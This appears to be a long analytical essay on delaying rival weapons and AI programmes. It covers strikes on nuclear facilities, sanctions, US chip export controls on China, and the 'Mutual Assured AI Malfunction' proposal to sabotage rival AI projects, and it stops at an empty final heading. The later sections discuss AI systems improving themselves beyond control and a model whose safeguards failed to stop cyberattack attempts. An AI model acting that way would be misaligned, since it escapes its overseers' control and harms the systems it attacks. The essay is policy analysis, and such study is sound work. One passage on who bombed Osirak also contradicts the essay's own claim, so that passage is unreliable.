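In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) summarise their research on every attack on a nuclear facility since 1941 and the times a government seriously considered an attack but held back. They count only two peacetime attacks, Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria.

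Wartime attacks on nuclear programs have an unimpressive record. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, describes the Allied attacks on a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear project. A British commando raid failed in 1942. In November 1943, hundreds of bombs set production back by a few months, and the next year saboteurs sank the ferry Germany was using to move the heavy water out. In the 1991 Gulf War, many American bombs missed Iraq's nuclear plants, and the United States did not know about some other plants.

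Fuhrmann and Kreps found that some attacks hindered the target's ability to build a bomb. Attacks were more effective if the state had put its main plant in one place, the attacker knew where everything was, and foreign suppliers then became reluctant to help. In January 2012 they warned that Iran met none of these conditions, since it had scattered its plants, might have secret ones and had the people to rebuild. They also thought an attack was less likely than the press suggested. Israel and the United States did attack thirteen years later, but they gained little time, so the warning about results has held up well.

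A programme with one vulnerable site is usually young. Fuhrmann notes that neither Iraq nor Syria was on the verge of building a bomb when Israel struck. Bombing therefore tends to work best when the evidence of danger is still weak and other governments have the most reason to condemn the attack. By the time the evidence is strong, the state may have several plants, some of them underground.

Attackers also choose their targets, which makes the record hard to interpret. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps studied strikes that states carried out or seriously considered between 1941 and 2000. They found that states attack when they fear what a rival would do with a bomb, and that the risk of retaliation or condemnation generally does not stop them. If the most feared rivals are also the most determined, their persistence after an attack is only weak evidence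 that the attack provoked them.

### Why programmes have become slower

Many programmes now move slowly even without sabotage or bombing. Hymans (2012), in *Botching the Bomb*, counts seven states that launched a dedicated weapons project before 1970. All seven got a bomb, after about seven years on average. Of the ten that had launched one since, three had succeeded, after about 17 years on average. Six had failed, and Iran's outcome was still undecided.

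Hymans blames management for the slowdown. A nuclear project needs many skilled people who cooperate and think for themselves, and rulers who manage by greed and fear get blame-shifting and corruption instead. He does not think the Non-Proliferation Treaty is the main reason, because its inspections and export controls became a formidable obstacle only in the 1990s, at least twenty years after the slowdown began. Poverty does not explain the slowdown well either, since China's programme did well despite a famine, while Iraq and Libya spent oil money for decades and failed.

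His best example is Iraq's programme under Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who took it over in the mid-1980s. In 1987 Kamel asked the head of the centrifuge team how long the first machine would take. The engineer thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so and promised one. Kamel gave him 45 days, and the rotor cracked on its first test run. War on the Rocks' *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* similarly attributes the failures in Iraq and Libya to dictators concentrating power in their own hands, which weakened the institutions they needed to run a complex project.

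The comparison rests on 17 projects, and the later ones differed from the earlier ones in more than their management. Most were in developing countries, and they began after the United States had started to oppose almost any new country getting nuclear weapons. Iran also fits Hymans's argument only partly. He thought mismanagement might keep it from a bomb for a very long time, and he advised outsiders not to interfere. Iran still has no bomb, but within ten years its enrichment had improved enough to cut its breakout time to a week.

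His account of attacks deserves more weight than his forecast. He argues that bombing and assassination can unite scientists behind leaders they would otherwise resent. In his account, this happened in Iraq after 1981, and the project went well for a while before Kamel took charge. If he is right, the provocation effect may be strongest in badly run programmes, which are also the most likely to fail if left alone.

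The importance of foreign supply is also disputed. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports R. Scott Kemp's argument that governments rely too heavily on keeping sensitive technology off the market because they wrongly believe that most countries cannot develop a bomb without it. If he is right, programmes as dependent on foreign supply as Syria's will become rarer, and cutting off a supplier will cause shorter delays.

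### Sanctions as a deterrent

Sanctions look almost useless if one counts only the times the United States imposed them. *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019) reviews a book by the political scientist Nicholas Miller, who found that imposed sanctions stopped an ongoing weapons programme in just 3 of 22 cases. One reviewer compares relying on this count to judging a speed limit by the number of fines, which leaves out the drivers who slowed down.

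*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) argues that sanctions work mainly by deterring states from starting nuclear weapons programmes. A government that depends heavily on the United States and expects sanctions will usually decide against seeking a bomb. Governments that go ahead have already accepted the risk of sanctions, so imposing them rarely changes their minds. Miller tests this argument on countries around the world between 1950 and 2000. Congress made the threat credible in the late 1970s by writing penalties into law, and after that only insulated, inward-looking regimes pursued nuclear weapons. *Nicholas Miller* (Brown University) counts nearly a dozen new programmes between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple since.

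The theory also explains two of the exceptions. South Korea and Taiwan started their weapons programs before Congress passed those laws and did not expect sanctions, so they still had a great deal to lose when the threat came.

The timing means that other explanations are possible. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was only a few years old, and the main nuclear exporters began to coordinate their controls in the mid-1970s. Miller's result holds when he accounts for treaty membership, but Saunders and colleagues note that it is hard to separate the effect of American policy from that of the other changes in those years. Even so, the longest delays may well be in countries where nobody ever had to slow a programme down.

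A threat of sanctions deters governments only if they can get relief by holding back, because a government that expects punishment either way has less reason to do so. In CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), Miller criticises the United States for keeping sanctions on Iraq after Iraq had dismantled its weapons programmes, and for restoring them on Iran while Iran was complying with the 2015 deal.

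Researchers disagree about how well inducements work. *The Right Tool for the Job* (Petrovics 2021) examines policies towards states that sought nuclear weapons from 1945 to 2012, including whether those policies made states speed up. It found that lasting offers of cooperation did most to make states step back, while coercion carried the greatest risk of making them speed up. Miller's book finds inducements less effective than sanctions. Coe replies in the roundtable that inducements failed with France and Pakistan because both expected to receive them whether they stopped or not.

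Lasting cooperation may also go mainly to friendly states, which are easier to persuade, so Petrovics's result could overstate how well cooperation works. The paper describes Syria as having "doubled down" after the 2007 raid, but inspectors' findings since Assad's fall do not support this. There have been so few peacetime strikes that misreading one could change the conclusion about such strikes in general.

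### Three gains and a cost

A delay can give other governments warning of a dash, give the state more years in which to abandon its programme, and give everyone else time to prepare. The value of a delay is the sum of these gains minus what it costs to obtain:

$$V = G_{\text{warning}} + G_{\text{abandonment}} + G_{\text{preparation}} - C$$

A longer breakout time or time to a weapon gives more warning, which helps only if somebody is watching and ready to act. The United States had such a warning with North Korea in 2002 and did not use it. The 2025 strikes on Iran may have added no warning time, because they also ended inspection of its enriched uranium.

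Delaying a nuclear program gives the state time to abandon it. This benefit is largest where something other than the delay is pushing the state to stop, as American leverage did in Taiwan. After 2018, little else was pushing Iran to stop, because the United States had withdrawn most of the benefits of restraint.

A government can use a delay to build defences, strengthen alliances, recruit spies or negotiate a better agreement. Governments have often wasted this time, as the United States did for much of the Agreed Framework. The other side prepares too, as Iran has at Pickaxe Mountain, and a delay that both sides use equally well may leave the attacker no better off.

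The downsides of delaying a program include casualties, expense, any increase in the rival's effort, and any damage to the credibility of later promises, such as the damage the intervention in Libya caused.

### Two illustrations

The numbers in both illustrations are assumptions, chosen to show how the reasoning works.

For the first, suppose that a state has a 3 percent chance each year of abandoning its programme. The chance that it keeps going through a ten-year delay is 0.97 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 74 percent. The delay therefore gives a 26 percent chance that the bomb never comes:

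$$1 - 0.97^{10} \approx 0.26$$

With a yearly chance of 1 percent the answer falls to 10 percent, and with 6 percent it rises to 46 percent.

Hymans's counts allow a rough check on the 3 percent yearly rate. Six of the nine later projects with a known result failed, which fits a yearly failure rate of about 6 percent if each would have needed 17 years. None of the seven earlier projects failed, which would happen about one time in five if each ran for seven years at a yearly rate of 3 percent. So 3 percent is not absurd, though some projects failed more because of war or foreign pressure than by free choice, and the rate must have been very different in Sweden and North Korea.

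The calculation also assumes that the delay does not affect the state's motives. Suppose that ten years of work remain, and that a strike adds five but also makes the leadership more determined, so that the yearly chance of abandonment drops from 3 percent to 1 percent. If the state still gets a bomb, it gets it five years later, but the chance that it gets one rises from 74 to 86 percent.

The second illustration concerns effort. A programme has $W$ years of work left at its present pace. A strike adds $A$ years of work, and the government responds by multiplying its effort by $k$. The bomb now takes $(W + A)/k$ years, which is less than $W$ if

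$$k > 1 + \frac{A}{W}$$

If a state is ten years from a bomb and a strike adds five years of work at its current pace, the delay disappears once the state raises its effort to 1.5 times the original level. If effort rises by a fifth, the bomb takes 12.5 years and half of the delay remains. If effort doubles, the bomb takes 7.5 years, which is two and a half years sooner than without the strike.

This assumes that speed rises in proportion to effort, which is generous to the programme. If speed rises only with the square root of effort, the government has to raise its effort to 2.25 times the original level to break even. Extra effort can also cause setbacks, as when Kamel pushed his engineers harder and a rotor broke.

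The same formula shows why a country can struggle to make up for a late strike. By the midpoints of the US intelligence estimates, the 2025 strikes lengthened Iran's time to a weapon from 4.5 to 10.5 months. Iran would therefore have to work about 2.3 times as hard to finish a bomb in the original 4.5 months.

The formula fails if there was no serious programme before. A state with only a vague ambition would never reach a bomb at its present pace, so $W$ is infinite, the threshold falls to 1 and any real effort brings the bomb closer. The factor $k$ also means little, because it compares the new effort with almost nothing. Reiter's figures for Iraq, 400 scientists before the raid and 7,000 later, would make $k$ 17.5. By the formula, with ten years of work left and five added, Iraq should have had a bomb in about ten months, but it still had none ten years later.

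If Braut-Hegghammer is right that the Osirak raid prompted Iraq to start a nuclear weapons programme, the important unknown is how likely Saddam was to start one anyway. Suppose the chance was 50 percent without the raid and 90 percent with it, and that any programme had a 3 percent chance of being abandoned each year. The raid would then have had to delay a bomb by about 19 years to avoid raising the overall chance that Iraq would get one. The highest estimate of the delay from the raid is Ehud Barak's, at 15 years.

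## US chip export controls on China

China's AI companies depend on foreign suppliers for their best chips, much as Syria depended on North Korea for its reactor. Since October 2022 the United States has tried to slow them down by restricting exports of advanced chips and the machines that make them. But China has the money and engineers to look for another route, as Iraq did when it turned to a secret programme after the Osirak raid. So far the controls have left China with far less computing power than the United States, but its best AI models trail American ones by only months.

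### Why chips are the bottleneck

Developers train an AI model by running an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the best ones, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* says that training OpenAI's GPT-4 required about 25,000 chips and cites estimates that a model could need millions by 2030. Running a finished model also takes chips, so a country's stock of them limits both how good its models are and how many people and companies can use AI.

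Advanced chips are easier to restrict than research methods, because chips are physical objects that few companies can make, while methods spread through publications. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and finds that several treat chips as the counterpart of fissile material. The comparison is limited because 25 kg of uranium-235 is roughly enough for a bomb, but no amount of computing power marks the point at which a country has advanced AI. Better methods also keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability. Delay here can only mean that China reaches a given level of ability later than it would have without the controls.

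### A fixed lead or the largest possible one

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now had to keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips. The first controls followed three weeks later.

The US export controls restricted chips based on how fast they do arithmetic and exchange data with one another. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes how Nvidia responded with two chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, which roughly matched its best products in arithmetic speed but exchanged data more slowly. These stayed legal for a year, during which Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion, according to congressional testimony by Gregory Allen. The United States banned both in October 2023. Nvidia then designed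 the H20, which had about 15 percent of the H200's arithmetic speed but was very good at running trained models. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before the Trump administration blocked sales in April 2025.

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for denying advanced computing power to foreign adversaries, David Feith notes in a Hudson Institute critique. But that December, the administration announced that it would approve sales of the H200 to China. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, calls this the most powerful AI chip the United States had ever approved for China. Trump still ruled out sales of Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation, so the policy looks much like the fixed lead that Sullivan had rejected.

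The most recent major change, which took effect on 19 November 2026, covers chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide companies based in China with more computing power than roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That is far too little to train a leading model. The limit applies to linked data centres as a group, so an operator cannot avoid it by dividing one large system among several buildings. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

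The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. American companies are exempt. In early December Congress was considering stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill.

### China's share of computing power

ChinaTalk estimated how much computing power Chinese companies could use before the new rule, in H100-equivalents. This unit is the number of H100 chips that would have the same arithmetic power.

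| Origin of the chips | Millions of H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally abroad | 0.46 | 0.40–0.57 |
| Smuggled into China | 0.45 | 0.19–1.35 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 0.90 | 0.56–1.10 |
| Rented in overseas data centres | 1.03 | 0.60–1.80 |
| Total | 2.8 | 1.8–4.8 |

ChinaTalk's total for China, including rented chips, is about an eighth of the world's supply of AI computing power. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that about 10 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China and 72 percent in the United States. Epoch AI counts chips by location, and without the rented chips ChinaTalk's figure would be about 9 percent, so the two estimates agree well.

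If these estimates are right, the November rule targets the largest source of China's computing power, more than a third of the total. ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use rented chips for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. But at least one leading company seems to train abroad. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, rents its training capacity and prioritizes overseas providers, according to *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026).

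### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI found that the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. In April 2026, the US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 cast doubt on these estimates in July. It beat the leading American models in a test of front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a web page, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ion Stoica, a co-founder of the company that ran the test, thought Chinese models might now be only two or three months behind. Guancha's *Chinese AI is only two or three months behind* (2026) quotes him and an unnamed executive at the American company Anthropic, who had estimated Anthropic's lead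 at 6 to 12 months that same week.

Kimi K3 did less well on harder tests. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It achieved the most serious kind of exploit on none of 41 known software flaws, while the best American models achieved it on 20.

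Some estimates express the gap as a percentage of test scores. Caixin Global (2026) reported 2.7 percent from Stanford University's AI Index, and *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate for June. These percentages are a poor measure of time, since a few points may take weeks or a year to gain.

A gap in months can also mislead, because when the leaders speed up, a follower can be fewer months behind and still have just as far to go. Epoch AI (2026) found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and many of which are Chinese, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap on its capability index was 8 points, which would take nearly seven months to gain at the rate of 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured for the leading models since late 2024. The gap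 in months was shorter than that probably because the leaders had been improving faster than usual.

Chinese models seem to trail US models by three to eight months, except possibly on cyber tasks. This gap doesn't show what the controls have achieved, because without them Chinese models might still have trailed or might have taken the lead.

The gap is small for a country with about a seventh of America's computing power, partly because following takes less computing power than leading. Chinese companies can read published research and use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. They can also concentrate their chips on a few models. The chip shortage may have more effect on how much AI they can sell. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, although lower prices explain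 some of the difference.

### What the shortage does to Chinese companies

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) provides the most direct evidence of delay, from unnamed people familiar with two Chinese companies. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. One source blamed this partly on American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. The new chip rule could push the release into 2027, but it had only just taken effect, so it cannot explain much of the original delay.

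Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas computing power entirely. The effect on the gap depends on how much each release improves. If Moonshot were still as close behind at each yearly release as it is at each half-yearly release now, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three, and the average gap would grow by only three months. If each release instead brought the same improvement as now but took twice as long, Moonshot would improve at half its present speed and fall another six months behind every year. The second outcome would be a much more serious delay, but it would take a year or two to tell it apart from the first.

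Both companies are also looking for ways around the shortage. Three days before the Business Times article appeared, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). Z.AI says a new design lets the model match others with two to three trillion parameters. The shortage probably encouraged this work, but efficient methods save money for any company that uses them, and American companies would have more chips to use them on.

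### Leaks and Chinese-made chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 is well above ChinaTalk's, and would be about a third of China's computing power. Trade statistics illustrate the method. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

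Chinese chip production has grown quickly since the controls began, and critics cite this as evidence that the controls provoked China into building a rival industry. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, made about 800,000 of them in 2025, and Epoch AI (2026) expects it to make 1.5 million in 2026. But some of this growth came from leaks. SemiAnalysis (2025) reports that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, from TSMC in breach of the controls. Huawei's best chip of 2025 also used South Korean memory.

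Huawei is now running out of that foreign stock. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese suppliers can provide enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that the best AI chips need, for only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips. Half of the 1.5 million will use slower memory. Huawei's main manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, and Epoch AI expects Chinese substitutes only after 2030. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that without foreign memory the share could stay around 1 percent through 2028.

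Futurum's *Escape Velocity* (2026) argues that China is one product generation behind in high-bandwidth memory, while Epoch AI says it is two behind. Memory is not the only limit on China's chip output. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

### What China would have done anyway

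China wanted its own chip industry long before the 2022 export controls. Contrary Research notes that a national plan of 2014 set up a $26.1 billion state fund and aimed for world leadership in every part of the supply chain by 2030. Chinese developers prefer Western chips when they can get them, according to Epoch AI, partly because the software for Chinese ones is unreliable. Every ban therefore gives Huawei buyers who would otherwise have chosen Nvidia, and their revenue and feedback help it improve.

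According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has said he leads a network of more than 2,000 companies working towards 70 percent self-sufficiency across the chip supply chain by 2028. In October 2026, China also proposed export controls on some of its own AI technology.

The provocation effect is probably real, but it has not come close to cancelling the delay in computing power. Huawei's 2026 output equals 4 percent of Nvidia's. If Chinese companies had been allowed to buy a tenth of what Nvidia made that year, they would have gained 2.3 million H100-equivalents, nearly as much as ChinaTalk's estimate of everything they could use.

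Supporters of the controls argue that this difference will matter more as AI needs more computing power, and that the worst leaks came from bad design and weak enforcement. IFP, an American think tank, wants to bar exports of the older chip-printing machines to China as well, because extra effort does little for a country that cannot make the chips.

The argument against the controls is that they have so far delayed progress in Chinese AI models by only a few months, and may lead China to build a chip industry that does not depend on foreign suppliers. The United States would then permanently lose its leverage, much as outsiders had little leverage over Iran once it could build its own centrifuges.

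Which side is right depends largely on when AI becomes decisive for national power. If that happens before about 2030, the controls will have held China back when it mattered, and the Chinese chip industry they encouraged will have developed too late. If it happens well after that, the United States may face a more self-reliant rival.

### What the United States has done with the lead

The United States has used the time mainly to build more AI. A few months' lead could also help with defence. Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3 for anyone to download, and the British and American testers found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. The best American models were already better at finding such attacks, so software companies could use them to repair weaknesses first. That works only if they finish within months, whereas the delays in South Korea and Taiwan lasted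 years.

The controls are less suited to changing China's mind, because China cannot get them lifted by agreeing to stop a specific activity. Miller's research on nuclear sanctions suggests that sanctions deter a country only if it can get relief by showing restraint. American policy has also changed direction several times since 2022, so Chinese companies have good reason to prepare for another ban even when sales are legal. Hatz cites a similar lesson from the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear technology, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to preserve American dominance. "Chips for Peace", a proposal Hatz reviews, would restrict chips only for countries outside an agreement and would share the benefits of AI with members. That would at least give China something to gain by accepting limits, but it would also require the United States to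 give up some of the lead that the controls are meant to protect.

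## Proposals to deter or disable rival AI projects by sabotage

Chip controls can slow China's AI companies in general, while a threat of sabotage can be aimed at a particular project. In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argued that if any state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the attempt, and that this prospect should deter every state from trying. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the AI data company Scale AI. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which either superpower could have destroyed the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

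### The proposal

The proposal is mainly about superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain the reasoning more fully in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics. They argue that a state with sole control of a superintelligence could invent weapons so quickly that even a nuclear-armed rival might be helpless. That state could promise restraint, but because of the commitment problem, no rival could rely on the promise.

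"Superintelligence Strategy" describes an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation builds the next, as the most likely route to a decisive lead. A state with a lead of a few months might then pull far ahead of its rivals, or lose control of what it had built. The risk of losing control would give even its allies a reason to interfere.

Sabotage would start small and covert and could escalate to open attacks on AI facilities, and eventually on other targets. The early steps would show how alarmed the rivals were and give the targeted state a chance to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja also want governments to discuss what they would not tolerate, allow inspections, and avoid fortifying their AI projects in ways that look threatening. They hope these measures would hold off the most dangerous projects "for some years", until governments could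 agree on something easier to verify. MAIM is therefore a policy of delay, and they compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

The idea of attacking data centres predates MAIM. In 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggested that countries enforcing an international moratorium on advanced AI should be willing to bomb a data centre that violated it. MAIM doesn't require such an agreement, but rivals must be able to detect a dangerous project, disable it in time and keep the conflict limited.

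### Seeing a rival's project

Large data centres are hard to hide, and the companies that run them are not good at keeping secrets from governments. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, expects China to follow American projects closely and doubts that American security could prevent this.

Seeing a data centre does not reveal what it is being used for. The same chips can answer customers' questions one week and do AI research the next, whereas the Syrian reactor at Al Kibar had no plausible use except making plutonium. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, warns that sudden advances could take rivals by surprise. David Abecassis adds in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* that developers themselves cannot predict how capable their next model will be, and that they can keep improving a model after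 training it. A foreign spy would have to judge a project's uses and progress from second-hand information.

AI also has no agreed threshold comparable to a significant quantity of uranium. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose treating fully automated AI research as a red line. Abecassis objects that AI takes over research gradually, so a state could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says the early stages of this shift are arguably visible already, because AI agents do so much of the programming at AI companies.

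Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need a precise threshold. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But everyone would notice if the grid went down, and a vague threat is less useful against something that happens inside a data centre and that outsiders may not recognise.

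Inspections would help, and the original proposal suggests using the threat of sabotage to demand them. Abecassis thinks this is circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish a violation that it needs inspections to detect. Pressure to accept inspections has had mixed results in nuclear cases. American pressure got inspectors into Taiwan's laboratories, but Taiwan depended on the United States for its defence. Iran treated the threat of further bombing as a reason to keep inspectors out.

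### Disabling it for long enough

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that advanced AI is unusually vulnerable to sabotage. Its developers need billions of dollars' worth of equipment, housed in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Developers also depend on a chip supply chain that a powerful state could block for months or years.

Past attacks on nuclear programmes worked best when the main plant was in one place and the state relied on foreign suppliers. AI projects fit the condition about foreign suppliers better than the one about a single site. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats a judgement he reached with two colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

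A trained model is also a file, so a copy stored elsewhere would survive the loss of the data centre that produced it. Unlike Iran, which needed its particular stock of uranium, a developer needs only one intact copy and enough working chips to run it. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the owner could rebuild the data centre or move the training elsewhere.

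A simple calculation suggests how quickly a country might recover. Suppose that its stock of AI chips doubles every year. Over the next year it will then receive as many chips as it has now, so even losing every chip would set its computing power back by only a year. If an attack destroys a fraction $f$ of the chips and deliveries continue as planned, the time in years to regain the old level is

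$$t = \log_2(1+f)$$

Losing half its chips would set the country back seven months, and losing nine-tenths would set it back eleven. These figures are too low if the country also has to replace buildings and power supplies, and far too low if the attacker also stops deliveries of new chips. But they may be too high for the most dangerous project, which might need only a fraction of the country's chips and could take over the surviving ones.

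Abecassis concludes that sabotage would only delay a rival, as Stuxnet at best delayed Iran's nuclear program. He argues that the threat of delay is too weak to deter a state seeking world dominance. He has taken part in exercises in which players representing the United States and China covertly sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both sides slowed down, but he has not yet seen sabotage stop AI development. He concedes that the sample is small.

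He may underrate short delays. A six-month setback did little to change Iran's prospects, but Chinese models seem to trail American ones by only three to eight months, so a setback of that length to American projects could erase the country's whole lead. Such a delay might satisfy a government that mainly feared falling behind, but not one that feared superintelligence in anyone's hands, because the project would resume.

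The follower could also catch up by stealing the leader's model. Wildeford and Delaney cite this as a reason to doubt that one country would pull far ahead. A defender of MAIM replied in the comments on their article that theft is arguably itself a form of sabotage, since it narrows the gap. Theft would also be much less provocative than an attack.

MAIM could probably do no more than delay rival AI projects. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect that better methods and chips will eventually let developers surpass today's frontier without large data centres. They still see some value in mutual deterrence because it would slow both sides down, rather than speeding them up as a race does.

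Each round of sabotage might also achieve less than the last. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, ask whether the available methods would run out as both sides strengthened their defences. Iran's record suggests they might, since Iran began digging under Pickaxe Mountain after the 2020 explosion at Natanz.

### Acting in time

If AI systems could improve themselves from a safe level to superintelligence within days or weeks, rivals would have little time to respond. Abecassis treats this as a serious possibility. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time at months to years, which they think is plenty of time to respond.

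Months may not be enough time to act. Israel bombed Al Kibar four or five months after the United States obtained photographs of its interior in the spring of 2007. If an intelligence recursion took six months, a government that moved at the same speed would have to discover it within the first month or two. Discovering Syria's project took about six years, and the CIA was also slow to notice Iraq's secret programme.

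A government also has to believe the danger is real. Wildeford and Delaney note that training AI is a normal commercial activity, unlike firing missiles at data centres. According to IAPS, influential people in China are more likely than influential Americans to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on rivals and prepare ways to disrupt them, and that attitudes will change as the stakes become clearer. They are probably right about the preparations, but a government would need much more conviction to order an attack.

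### Keeping the conflict limited

None of the countries whose nuclear programmes Israel and the United States bombed had nuclear weapons, but Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would apply mainly to the United States and China, which both have them. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States reserved the right to answer some cyberattacks with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, in which case their threat of sabotage would not be credible.

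Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine either country going to war over activity that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think a government might take that risk again if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly.

An attack could also hit the wrong target. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a scenario in which a state starts to hide its projects and its rival, as a result, fires missiles at the wrong data centre. Mazarr and his colleagues feared that such constant suspicion would produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

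Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM, and that graduated responses and regular talks should reduce them. This is a good answer to critics who compare MAIM with a world in which nobody feels threatened, but it does not show that rivals would follow the rules. It would be especially hard for states to accept leaving their most valuable projects open to attack and trusting rivals to attack only for good reason. Mazarr points out that stability during the Cold War came from each side's ability to retaliate after being hit, so both had reason to protect their weapons.

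Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI, describe a similar world, which they call "Threat of Sabotage". They think its stability would depend on how well states could see each other's projects, how well they could sabotage them, and how long a state would need to get dangerously far ahead in secret. Security would have to be good enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but poor enough for rival governments to spy on it. They rate the risk of war in this world as high, compared with medium if governments continue to regulate AI lightly. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as medium instead of high, because development would be slower. They would prefer an international agreement that halts the most advanced work.

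### Who would be most likely to attack

RAND has also studied how likely a preventive attack would be if states came close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across a broad range of tasks. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider how large and sudden the expected shift in power would be, whether an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders expected conflict anyway. They judge that war is unlikely in absolute terms, and find that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions.

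The nuclear record partly fits the second finding. Israel is widely believed to have had nuclear weapons well before 1981, so the Israeli and American strikes on Iraq, Syria and Iran all came from states that already had the bomb. Iran is an exception, since it had no nuclear weapons when it bombed the Osirak site in 1980. A nuclear monopoly does not always lead to an attack, since the United States did not attack the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1949. But MAIM is supposed to let the country that is behind restrain the one that is ahead, and the country behind would usually have less to attack with and more to fear from retaliation.

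RAND's remedy also conflicts with MAIM. According to Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, the study recommends "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers" so that an attack would achieve less. These would make a rival less tempted to strike, but would also weaken the threat meant to restrain an ambitious state. Which effect matters more depends on whether a mistaken attack or an unchecked bid for dominance is the greater danger. RAND's view seems more convincing at present, because governments cannot yet reliably tell whether such a bid is under way.

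### Strategists' advice in 2026

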